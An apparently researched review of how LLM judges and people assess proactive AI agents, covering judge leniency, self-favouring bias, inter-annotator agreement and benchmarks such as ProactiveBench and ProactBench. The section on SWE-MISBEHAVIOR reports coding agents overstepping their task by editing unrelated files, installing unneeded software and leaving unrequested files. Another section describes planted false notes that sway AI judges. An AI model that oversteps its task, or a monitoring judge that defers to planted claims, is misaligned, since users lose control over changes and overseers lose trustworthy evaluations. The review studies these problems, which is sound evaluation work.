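GPT-4o's verdicts don't show the 50-point difference between the agents, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's verdicts reverse their order. A developer who trained an agent on the LLaMA verdicts would teach it to interrupt as often as possible. Correcting the GPT-4o totals for judge error would not recover the difference, because the verdicts contain almost no information about what people wanted.

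These four judges date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would judge. The two biases are still worth measuring separately, because a single agreement figure can hide either one. Lu and colleagues released their code and data, so repeating the comparison with newer judges should take little work.

### A judge trained on people's labels

Lu and colleagues built the reward model by training LLaMA-3.1-8B, the judge most biased towards action, on the other 1,640 labelled entries. Training took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs. The trained model approved every wanted offer and no unwanted one. Its F1 was 91.8%, its kappa 0.83, and its accuracy 91.67%, the same figure they give for the annotators' consistency. The small model could evidently learn the distinction from enough human-labelled examples.

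All ten of the reward model's errors concerned silence: it approved six silences when the user needed help and rejected four when the user did not. It therefore agreed with people on 100% of offers but 83% of silences. An example published by Lu and colleagues suggests a possible cause. A user searches for remote-working software, scrolls through the results and switches between tabs while the agent does nothing. The reward model approves, explaining in the user's voice that the user has not "indicated a need for assistance". But a proactive agent is supposed to help before the user indicates a need, so this reasoning would excuse almost every missed need. The annotators may not be the source of the reasoning, since GPT-4o wrote the detailed explanations that accompany their verdicts.

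The test is too small to show that the reward model never approves unwanted offers. A judge that wrongly approved one in ten unwanted offers would still reject 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). Across all 120 items, the 95% confidence interval for the reward model's accuracy is about 85% to 95%.

The test items also came from the same collection as the training data. At five predictions per event, the 1,760 entries cover 352 events. Lu and colleagues say they split the entries randomly into training and test sets. If they didn't keep entries from the same event together, nearly every test item shared an event with at least one training item. Whether the user needed help is the same for all predictions about an event, so the reward model could have learned some of the answers in training. A purely random draw would rarely produce exactly 30 items in each case, so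 they probably made some further selection, but the two sets could still have shared events.

The four cases also leave out a common failure, in which the user needs help but the agent offers the wrong kind. If each case has 30 items, the test included none of these failures. Yet the benchmark's results seem to depend on them. When GPT-4o-mini, now as the agent under test, made one proposal at a time, the reward model approved about 35% of its proposals. When it could make up to three at once and needed only one approval, it succeeded about 65% of the time. Extra proposals should not help when the user needs nothing, so the reward model seems to have rejected many single proposals because they offered the wrong help.

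Alternatively, some of the extra approvals may have been mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves one unwanted offer in ten and its errors are independent, it will approve at least one of three unwanted offers about 27% of the time. The 120-item test can't show which explanation is right.

Lu and colleagues also had the reward model give agents feedback on a draft decision and then score the revised version. With this feedback, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 64.0%, but its recall, the share of needs it met out of those it met or missed by staying silent, fell from 100% to 55.5%. The researchers observed that agents tended to fall silent after feedback. The reward model agreed with people least when judging silence, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement people would confirm.

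The labels came from computer-science students who read a list of events, not from people whom an agent had interrupted. The students could judge whether an offer made sense for the person described, but they were less able to judge whether it was worth interrupting that person for. A reward model that matched their labels perfectly would have the same limitation.

### How ProactBench guards its grading

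ProactBench (Harfi et al., 2026), a benchmark of unstated needs in conversation, gives its judge a more specific task than deciding whether the user wanted help. For each scored reply, the planner model (GPT-5.4) writes criteria for a pass, a partial pass and a fail, based only on details the user has already disclosed. The judge, also GPT-5.4, applies these criteria and must quote the words in the reply that support its verdict.

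Harfi and colleagues withhold information from each model to prevent particular errors. The assistant receives only the conversation, so it can't tailor its replies to the criteria. Neither the planner nor the judge receives the simulated user's communication style, such as blunt or chatty, so the planner can't write criteria that reward a matching tone. The researchers acknowledge that this separation is incomplete, since the model that drafted the plan for each conversation did receive the style, because a terse user reveals fewer details per message.

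A model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Pro, audited the plans. It checked whether they revealed nothing to the assistant in advance, whether the user's disclosures were enough to infer the hidden goal, whether the plan suited the user described, and whether the planned inferences were specific. It passed 210 of 250 plans, and Harfi and colleagues dropped the other 40. The audit took place before the conversations, so it did not cover the grades or the final criteria, which the planner wrote during the conversations.

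To see whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own family, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven models' replies from 50 conversations. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.46. GPT-5.4 gave GPT-5.5 the highest overall score, but both other judges scored Qwen3.5-397B highest.

The clearest discrepancy was in replies after the user had said that the task was finished. These are the scores out of 100, counting a partial pass as half:

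| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Second-placed model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7 | 28.7 |

GPT-5.5 scores 17 to 19 points higher with the judge from its own family than with the other two judges, while the second-placed model's score barely changes. Harfi and colleagues call this consistent with mild self-affinity, but "mild" seems too weak, because GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 25.5 points with its own family's judge to 8.2 or 5.0 with the others. GPT-5.5 still ranks first with all three. The judges also all used criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote, so comparing them would not reveal any advantage the criteria gave GPT-5.5.

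### What people checked in ProactBench

People did check the judge. Harfi and colleagues recruited workers on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and kept 258 ratings from 17 of them. The raters saw the conversation, the details disclosed so far, the reply and the planner's criteria, but not the judge's verdict. For 45 replies with at least three ratings, this is how their majority compared with GPT-5.4:

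| Raters' majority | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass | 3 | 7 | 15 |

GPT-5.4 and people agreed exactly on 29 of 45 replies, or 64%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.59, with a wide confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.79. GPT-5.4 was stricter than people in 11 of the 16 disagreements and more lenient in five. Chance could easily produce that imbalance, but GPT-5.4 showed no sign here of the indiscriminate approval that GPT-4o showed in ProactiveBench.

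Harfi and colleagues excluded one rater under a rule, set in advance, that removed anyone whose agreement with GPT-5.4 was close to chance. The rule favours the judge, and disagreement with the judge is a poor test of a rater's care because it is what the study was meant to measure. Including that rater lowers the weighted kappa for individual ratings only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48.

The two benchmarks' agreement figures measure different things. The ProactiveBench annotators decided for themselves whether somebody would want help. The ProactBench raters had criteria specifying what a good reply would add, and judged whether the reply added it. Their agreement with GPT-5.4 shows that the judge applies the criteria roughly as people do, but not that the user would have welcomed the addition.

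ProactBench also never treats adding nothing as the right choice, because it scores only moments when the planner believed the assistant should contribute something the user hadn't asked for. In one conversation, a user who has been organising food for a trip writes "I'm calling this solved" and mentions packing it that night. GPT-5.5 replies with a friendly send-off, and the judge fails the reply because it adds nothing new. Some people who write that message would welcome another tip, and others really are finished. The criteria don't distinguish between these users, so a judge could agree with the criteria perfectly without ever having to recognise unwanted help.

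A second human study comes closer to measuring what people want. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote its replies to users who had finished their task, this time with the criteria as instructions. Eight workers compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 80% of 144 comparisons. When the judge had already passed the original, they still preferred the new version 70% of the time.

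Harfi and colleagues conclude that people want this kind of proactivity. But they asked the workers which reply was "more helpful and proactive", a question worded as if initiative were a virtue. Someone reading another person's conversation can also appreciate a packing tip that would irritate a person about to leave. The researchers themselves call for preference data from real users' sessions, so that models can learn when initiative is welcome.

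## Leniency when model judges score quality and overstepping

After an agent acts, an LLM judge can grade how good the interaction was and whether the agent did more than its task required. A lenient judge gives higher marks than people do, or overlooks steps that people consider overstepping. Most comparisons of LLM and human grades come from tasks that the user started, though some cover extra steps nobody requested.

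### Separating leniency from inaccuracy

A judge can make many mistakes without being lenient if it fails good work as often as it passes bad work. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used a simple model to separate leniency from general inaccuracy. They collected nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions and had 11 judge models mark each answer correct or incorrect against a reference. Individual human graders agreed with their group's majority verdict on 98.5% of a sample of these answers, so disagreements between people and judges were mostly the judges' mistakes.

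In the model, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$. On the remaining items it passes the answer with probability $P_+$, whether or not the answer deserves it. A $P_+$ above 0.5 indicates leniency. This gives two error rates:

$$\text{wrong answers passed} = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad \text{right answers failed} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a $P_c$ of 0.70 and a $P_+$ of 0.87. By this model it passes 0.30 × 0.87, or 26%, of wrong answers and fails only 0.30 × 0.13, or 4%, of right ones. The same calculation for three other judges gives:

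| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |

Mistral 7B and JudgeLM 7B agreed with people almost equally well (0.66 and 0.65 on a measure similar to kappa), but one was lenient and the other strict.

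$P_+$ is a judge's false-approval rate divided by the sum of its false-approval and false-rejection rates, so anyone who has both the judge's and people's verdicts on the same items can calculate it. GPT-4o, which approved nearly everything in ProactiveBench's test, has a $P_c$ of 0.02 and a $P_+$ of 1.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen their participants' customer-service conversations for quality, and compared its judgments with an author's labels for 51 of them. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 good conversations (15%) and passed 2 of the 11 bad ones (18%), which makes $P_+$ about 0.55. On this small sample, it was neither strict nor lenient. Zhou and colleagues describe it as conservative because it wrongly rejected more conversations than it wrongly passed, but there were also far more good conversations than bad ones.

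Consistent leniency changes scores more than rankings. If a share $s$ of an agent's work is good, the judge passes a share $P_c s + (1-P_c)P_+$ of it. If two agents do good work 40% and 60% of the time, a judge with Mistral 7B's values of $P_c$ and $P_+$ would pass 54% and 68% of their work. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but their order stays the same. Mistral 7B ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

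The ranking of agents is reliable only if the judge treats every agent's mistakes alike, and judges are more lenient about some mistakes than others. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer. An agent that tends to leave work half-finished would therefore gain more from this judge than an agent that gets things plainly wrong. Some judges also passed answers that made no sense. Llama 2 70B marked a considerable number of answers correct that said only "Sure". Thakur and colleagues suspect that such judges were grading the reference answer by mistake.

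These judges are old, and trivia answers are much easier to grade than an agent's conduct, so the distinction between the two parameters is now more useful than their values.

### People and GPT-5.1 on the same conversations

Whether someone enjoyed dealing with an agent has no reference answer. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, each participant filled in a survey after the conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversation. The table gives the average difference between GPT-5.1's answers and the participants' answers. The questions had different numbers of options, so the last column gives each difference as a share of the full scale, assuming equal steps between options.

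| Question | Options | GPT-5.1 minus people | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | +55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | +21% |
| How well did it perform overall? | 5 | about +0.7 | +18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | −4% |

GPT-5.1 was very lenient about human-likeness, moderately lenient about overall performance and reuse, and slightly strict about task completion, so no single correction would fit all four questions. The task-completion result, in the last row, is an exception to the study's summary that simulated users' feedback is "uniformly more positive" than people's.

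The record holds more of the answer to some questions than to others. To judge task completion, GPT-5.1 could compare the customer's instructions with what the agent said it had done. Whether an agent feels human-like, or whether someone would use it again, depends on an impression that only the person in the conversation had. Participants had to type their own messages and wait for replies, and the chat page showed some of the agent's intermediate steps, which some participants found wordy. Judging whether an unprompted action was annoying is more like judging human-likeness or willingness to return than judging task completion, so an LLM judge may well be too generous about it.

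People's answers about task completion aren't entirely reliable either. The benchmark's own programmed check compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, and they acknowledge errors in the benchmark's tasks and checks.

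Participants' ratings may also have been wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they will probably believe an agent that says it has issued a refund. GPT-5.1's slightly lower rating for task completion may therefore be more accurate than the participants' rating. Participants' ratings of unprompted actions would have the same problem, because they can't mark an agent down for a change they didn't notice.

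More capable models did not necessarily match human ratings of conversations more closely. On a scale where 100 means ratings identical to people's, GPT-5.1 scored 72.1, while Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and smaller model, scored 78.3. However, Claude 3 Haiku was among the worst at imitating how customers write.

### Asking a judge to be cautious

The easiest remedy for an overly generous judge is to tell it that it is too generous. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AMUSER, a system in which a language model browses a bank's or clothing shop's website as a particular kind of customer and then suggests changes to the site. GPT-5.4 judged whether each suggestion would improve that customer's experience. Three doctoral students with engineering experience judged 43 of the suggestions after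 watching recordings of the simulated visits.

GPT-5.4 rated as useful 43% of the suggestions that the experts had rejected, a false-positive rate of 0.43. After the researchers added one sentence encouraging conservative judgments, kappa between the judge and the experts' majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48. A newer judge, GPT-5.5, reached a kappa of 0.59.

The extra sentence raised kappa by only 0.08. With 43 items, if chance agreement is around 50%, that is about two more suggestions on which the judge agreed with the experts. The researchers also appear to have tested the sentence on the same suggestions that had revealed the problem. Kappa combines both kinds of error, so a judge that had begun to reject good suggestions could show the same rise as one that was still too generous.

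Other results from the study suggest that the judge became less generous. It rated as useful only 14% of the suggestions that a simpler system had based on a site's homepage. A judge that passed 43% of bad suggestions, and good ones at least as often, would have approved at least 43% of them. Either the cautionary sentence greatly reduced the judge's false approvals or the homepage suggestions were easier to recognise as poor.

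Chowdhury and colleagues use the experts' agreement with one another, a mean kappa of 0.724, as the upper limit and calculate that GPT-5.4 reached 67% of it. This comparison probably understates the judge's performance. The experts' kappa was only 0.38 when they worked alone and rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements and changed nine labels. The 0.724 therefore almost certainly describes their agreement after the discussion, which did not include the judge. The two expert figures come from slightly different versions of kappa, but GPT-5.4 seems to have agreed with the experts' final verdicts at least as well as the experts first agreed with one another.

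### Judging whether an agent overstepped

Quality ratings usually assess work that somebody wanted, whereas judging overstepping means assessing what else the agent did. The closest evidence on overstepping comes from programming. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents narrow jobs, such as completing one function, deleting one file or running a test, and looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Many of the violations were actions the user hadn't requested, such as changing an unrelated file or installing software that the job didn't need.

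Programs detect seven of the 11 kinds by examining the code and comparing the files before and after the run. These include creating, changing or deleting files without a request, so a judge's leniency can't affect those counts. The other four kinds require someone to read the log of what the agent did, and Gemini 3 Flash serves as the judge. To test it, three annotators labelled 200 logs, and the majority decided. Gemini's verdicts compared with theirs as follows:

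| What the judge looked for | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Required files left unread, or other files read | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failure to do the requested task | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Unnecessary changes to the computing environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Excessive use of computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

For the last two kinds, Gemini agreed with people more than 90% of the time, which was no better than chance. Do and colleagues attribute this to the violations being rare. When almost every log is clean, two raters will agree on most of them by chance, and a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero.

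The explanation is correct but incomplete, and the counts behind the figures are less reassuring. If violations were rare, only one set of counts fits the published agreement and kappa for all three judges on the same 200 logs. By these counts, the annotators found one unnecessary change to the environment, which Gemini missed while flagging 14 other logs. They also found three cases of excessive resource use, and Gemini missed all three while flagging ten other logs. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators on 99.5% of logs for environment changes and 98.5% for resource use, more often than Gemini did.

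Gemini was therefore too strict about these violations, at least by the annotators' standard. The other judges differed widely in how often they flagged problems. By the same reconstruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 105 of the 200 logs for excessive resource use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged one. The sample has too few real violations to estimate how many a judge would miss if they were common.

This strictness affects the benchmark's headline results. Gemini judged that one agent had compromised its environment in 53% of the jobs that involved running or testing code, but people might have found far fewer violations. The instructions may explain part of the difference. The annotators had to leave ambiguous cases of resource use unflagged, but the judge's prompt contained no such rule.

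Gemini did best when it could compare the log with a list of files the agent should read. It did badly when it had to infer what the job required, which is the main difficulty in judging unprompted actions. Even a list didn't help every judge, and on the same question about files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a kappa of 0.08 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a kappa of −0.01.

Comparing files by program avoids these errors, but it can only establish that a change was unrequested. Claude Code left unrequested files in 79% of the jobs that involved running or testing code. Agents were not penalized for temporary test files they later removed, but a leftover test script counted as a violation even if the developer would have been glad to keep it.

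### False hints and the judge's own evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could check an agent's work for themselves by running code, querying databases and opening the files the agent had worked on. Each judge assessed whether the agent had completed its task, then assessed the same task again with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

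Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this false note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. Even a hesitant remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten. In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived both with and without the note, but with it, the judge lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the agent.

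The judges usually had the right evidence. A panel of three models classified the wrongly overturned verdicts and found that the judge had reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note in 75% of those from Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Both Claude models also changed their verdicts somewhat more often when they investigated for longer. Difficult tasks could lead to both longer investigations and less certain verdicts, so this doesn't show that investigation made the models more suggestible.

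In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge that the agent had made a specific error influenced it much more than asking it to check for that error. Hints with "definitely" had more effect than hints with "might", and an expert's opinion had more effect than another model's.

Brown and colleagues found that, on four of the five sets of tasks, false notes claiming failure persuaded judges to reject good work more easily than false notes claiming success persuaded them to approve bad work. If the judges were simply lenient, the opposite should have happened. The exception was the fifth set, software repairs, where the agents' own passing tests may have made the claim of success more convincing.

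The study was about task success, but the records of simulated tests may contain similar hints about overstepping. A simulated customer who thanks the agent for changing the wrong booking gives the judge a reason to think the change was welcome. Compliance bias in the simulated user would then cause leniency in the judge, and the two errors would add up in the agent's favour. Brown and colleagues put some of their hints in the record, as messages from the agent, and these had roughly half the effect of hints in the judge's instructions. They didn't test thanks from a user, so it isn't known whether politeness has this effect.

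A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced both the harm and the benefit of the note. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

The warning's value depends on how accurate the judge is without the notes. If a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, notes that contradict it would make about 14 right verdicts wrong and six wrong verdicts right. With the warning, they would make four right verdicts wrong and about two wrong verdicts right, so the net loss falls from roughly eight verdicts to two. By this calculation, the warning helps any judge that is right more than about 58% of the time. However, real reviewers' notes are sometimes right when the judge is right, and Brown and colleagues knew what kind of hint the warning had to counter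 when they wrote it.

Another common precaution is to use several judges. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, had three models grade security agents' reports on 280 separate points and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusually strict or lenient judge, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. The same note swayed all four of Brown and colleagues' judges.

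### Asking the people affected

Neither ProactiveBench's annotators nor the people who labelled the coding agents' logs were themselves affected by what the agents did. The participants in the customer-service study had dealt with the agent themselves, but they were playing a role, and no rating question covered whether the agent had done more than they wanted.

The students in Pu and colleagues' programming study were closer to affected users, because the agent could edit code they were still writing. But the study did not compare their responses with an LLM judge's verdicts on the same edits. So none of these studies shows whether an LLM judge can recognise when an unrequested action is unwelcome to the person it affects.

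Such a comparison would be fairly simple in programming, where software already records every change. Researchers could show developers each unrequested change the next day and ask whether they want to keep it and whether they minded the agent making it. They could give a judge the same record. The two questions need separate answers because a developer may keep a useful change and still think the agent should have asked first.

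## How far people agree on when an agent should step in

Testing an LLM judge against people assumes that people roughly agree with each other. If two people disagree about whether an agent should have stepped in, no judge can agree with both. The level of agreement among people therefore limits how well a judge can do.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. On its own, it says little. Suppose two people each read a record of 100 moments and mark those at which an agent should have stepped in. Here are two invented outcomes:

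| Interventions are | Both mark | Only the first marks | Only the second marks | Neither marks | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Rare | 0 | 4 | 4 | 92 | 92% | 92.3% | −0.04 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by marking moments at random, each at their own usual rate:

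$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the first row, each person marks half the moments, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42/0.5, or 0.84. In the second row, each person marks only four moments, so $p_e$ is $0.04^2 + 0.96^2$, or about 0.923. The two people agree on 92% of moments but never mark the same one, so they agree only on when the agent should stay silent.

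Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. For proactive agents, the low kappa is the more informative number, because the aim is to find the few moments that call for action. But it is also unstable. If the two people in the second row had agreed on just one of the four moments each chose, kappa would have risen from −0.04 to 0.22.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for three or more raters:

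$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often two ratings of the same item differ, and $D_e$ is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Krippendorff's tentative minimum alpha for reliable data is 0.667.

### Judging a given offer

The annotators for ProactiveBench seem to have agreed well. Lu and colleagues report their consistency on the 120 test items as "over 91.67%" in one place and "up to 91.67%" in another, but they don't define the measure or correct it for chance.

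The figure equals 110 out of 120, so it may mean that all three annotators agreed on 110 items. It could also be the average agreement between pairs of annotators, or between each annotator and the majority. Since the majority approved half the items, alpha would be about 0.89 on the first reading, 0.83 on the second and 0.67 on the third. All three values are far above chance.

### Choosing the moment

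Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators a harder task. They read the record of a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy library. For each action, they decided whether someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it was unsure about. Their instructions were to treat intervention as the exception.

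The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three. Ignoring the type of intervention, each pair compares as follows:

| Annotators | Actions each flagged | Actions both flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 6 | 3 | 86% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 8 and 15 | 3 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 6 and 15 | 0 | 63% | −0.18 |

Alpha for all three annotators is 0.047, barely above chance. One annotator alone flagged 17 actions and two flagged another six. On each of these 23 disputed actions, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is $23 \times \tfrac{2}{3} / 56$, or 0.274. This is close to the 0.287 expected for random pairs from the 168 ratings.

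Some of the disagreement is about how often to step in. A chose eight actions, B six and C fifteen, so even if all of B's choices had been among A's, and all of A's among C's, alpha would have reached only 0.63. The rest of the disagreement is about which actions to choose. A, B and C also disagreed about what kind of intervention was needed. The published figures imply that each of the 17 "clarify" flags fell on a different action.

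The calculation counts two annotators who would interrupt one action apart as disagreeing twice, although the agent's user would hardly notice the difference. Modgil released the labels, so anyone could check how much agreement improves when such close answers count as matches.

The task was also hard to explain. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify", apparently labelling what kind of step each one was. Modgil discarded those labels and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions.

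### Why the two results differ

ProactiveBench's annotators only had to accept or reject a specific offer. Some offers are easy to reject, as in one published example where a user switches to a code editor and does nothing there, and the agent suggests opening a terminal. Modgil's annotators had to search for the right moments themselves and imagine what an intervention would say. Two people could easily accept the same offer at action 42 even if, choosing the moment themselves, one would have stepped in at action 40 and the other at 44.

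The mix of items also differed. Half of ProactiveBench's test items deserved approval, while Modgil's annotators were looking for rare cases, an imbalance that lowers kappa and alpha for the same raw agreement. A proactive agent has to find the right moment and then make an offer the user will accept. High agreement about offers is weak evidence that people would agree on the timing.

Modgil's result is a reason for caution, but it can't show how widely people in general would disagree. The study has one author, one labelled run and only three annotators. Modgil has also published an erratum correcting the explanation for a separate finding, about a monitor that estimated the agent's "frustration" and raised alarms almost constantly. The human labels did not depend on that monitor.

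The annotators were also judging interruptions to a coding agent rather than a person, so they had to decide whether its work was going wrong, but not whether the interruption would annoy it or break its concentration. People might disagree more when they have to consider those effects too, or less when they can see that someone is on the phone.

Modgil gave the same instructions to language models. GPT-5.4-mini never called for an intervention, whether it saw only the agent's last three thoughts or the whole history. GPT-4o did the opposite in ProactiveBench, where it tended to accept unwanted offers, although both judges were lenient towards the agent they assessed. With the whole history, the larger GPT-5.4 told the agent to reflect at 18 actions, compared with two to five for the human annotators. A Claude model did so at six actions in one run and 13 in another with the same settings.

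### Acceptance, later opinion and the onlooker

People's answers can also differ because researchers ask in different ways. A benchmark could measure which interventions users accept at the time, what users think of the agent afterwards, or what an onlooker thinks the users would have wanted.

A 2024 experiment shows how far the first two can differ. Six people each spent about two and a half hours in a rented flat with what they believed was a proactive voice assistant. Six design students played the assistant from another building, watching through cameras and typing what it said. The students started or extended conversations on their own initiative 180 times.

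The users often declined or ignored suggestions they liked. One was in bed looking at her phone when the assistant offered to turn off the television. She told it to leave the television on, but later said she wanted the assistant to keep asking because she was sometimes too lazy to turn the television off herself. Another rejected one film recommendation after another. The student playing the assistant took this as failure and stopped, but the user saw her refusals as teaching the assistant her taste and wanted it to continue.

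The gap was in the opposite direction for unprompted actions. A user who was playing the guitar liked the assistant's offer to turn down the background music, but would not have wanted it to do so without asking. A user's acceptance of a proposal is therefore poor evidence that they would have welcomed the same action without being asked.

These later opinions may be too kind. The researchers interviewed each user together with the student who had played the assistant, just after revealing that the assistant had been a person. Few people would tell someone to their face that their suggestions had been a nuisance. The users were also in a new place with nothing urgent to do, and the experiment covered only their first few hours with the assistant.

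A cleaner comparison would have the same people rate the same offers when they arrive and again some days later, but no published study appears to have done this for proactive agents. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that uses wearable sensor data, 20 people judged whether its help was well timed, but from recorded situations. Xuan and colleagues, in their study with 1,000 personas, at least assess the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent at individual moments separately from people's overall impression of it.

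Onlookers are the cheapest source of labels, but there is good evidence that they misjudge how interruptible people are. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) recorded four university administrators in their offices. About twice an hour, a computer asked them to rate how interruptible they were from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). Forty observers then watched recordings of the 15 or 30 seconds before a rating and guessed the rating.

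The observers chose the correct rating 30.7% of the time, compared with 29.4% for always guessing the most common rating. When they only had to separate "highly non-interruptible" from everything else, they were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 70.6% for always guessing the more common answer. The most confident observers were no more accurate than the rest, and longer clips didn't improve accuracy significantly.

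The observers also tended to overestimate how interruptible the office workers were. They rated the workers as more interruptible than the workers rated themselves in 50.5% of cases, and as less interruptible in 18.7%. Fogarty and colleagues suggest self-interest may play a part, since the observers had to imagine they were about to interrupt. ProactiveBench's annotators were judging on the user's behalf, so they may have had less of this bias, but they too could see only the user's activity. Avrahami, Fogarty and Hudson later found that a closed office door changed observers' estimates but not the workers' own ratings, so observers can also rely on cues that don't matter to the workers.

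Which response should be the standard depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The best evidence of whether an offer came at a good moment is the recipient's response at the time. A refusal is ambiguous evidence of whether the agent should make that kind of offer at all, so researchers need to ask afterwards whether the person would like to hear it again. An onlooker's judgment is a reasonable substitute when an offer is plainly useless or plainly relevant, but a weak one when the answer depends on whether the recipient minds the offer.

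### People who want more or less initiative

Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question about themselves. Fogarty and colleagues chose four people with similar jobs, but one reported being highly interruptible in 31.5% of ratings and the other three in 7% to 10%. The same person also reported being highly non-interruptible in 34.5% of ratings, so an average would describe this person poorly.

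In the voice-assistant experiment, a student suggested turning off the lights to make a horror film more immersive, which the student would have liked. The user loved horror films but refused because she would have been too scared. Participants in the *ProAgent* study also differed in how much they valued proactive help.

It is harder to predict which people want which kinds of initiative. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) cites a 2020 survey by Meurisch and colleagues in which personality and social background affected what people expected of proactive systems. But *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that participants' personality alone did not reliably predict behavior such as the number and length of their messages. The match between a person's personality and the assistant's was associated with trust and willingness to delegate. Participants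 started those searches themselves, so the result may not carry over to unprompted offers. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a simulated user prompted with a few personality traits will show the same preferences about initiative as a person with those traits.

### A majority label or a spread of views

Benchmark designers usually respond to disagreement by taking a majority vote, as Lu and colleagues did with their three annotators. A two-to-one vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one. Suppose that 60% of people would welcome an offer at a certain kind of moment. If the label matches the majority view, an agent that always speaks at such moments scores 100% and one that stays silent scores zero, even though the first would please 60% of people and the second 40%.

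A small panel of annotators can miss the majority view by chance. If 60% of a population favours speaking at a given moment, at least two of three annotators chosen at random from it will favour speaking only 64.8% of the time ($0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$). About a third of such moments would therefore get the wrong label, and an agent that always followed the true majority would be marked wrong on them.

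Modgil recommends treating the right timing as a distribution of opinions from many annotators. A benchmark could then give an agent credit for the share of people who would agree with each decision:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_i\,p_i + (1-a_i)(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who would step in at moment $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the agent steps in and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is now below 100% whenever people disagree, and contested moments affect the comparison of agents less than clear ones do.

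Some designers instead remove the cases that reviewers cannot settle. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of when an agent should speak up in a group conversation. Several language models first labelled each moment, and two doctoral students then reviewed 740 moments where the models disagreed or the evidence was unclear. The students settled 694 and removed the other 46. The paper calls the results reference annotations rather than ground truth, which is appropriate because at least 1,750 of the 2,444 real examples have model labels that the students did not review.

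*FLUID* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that guide people through practical tasks, sorts interventions into necessary, optional and excluded, and scores only the necessary ones for correctness and timing. Confirming a quantity that the user has asked about is necessary, while saying "Great" after a correct pour is optional. This avoids penalising an assistant over a matter of taste, but those scores don't measure whether frequent optional remarks would irritate the user.

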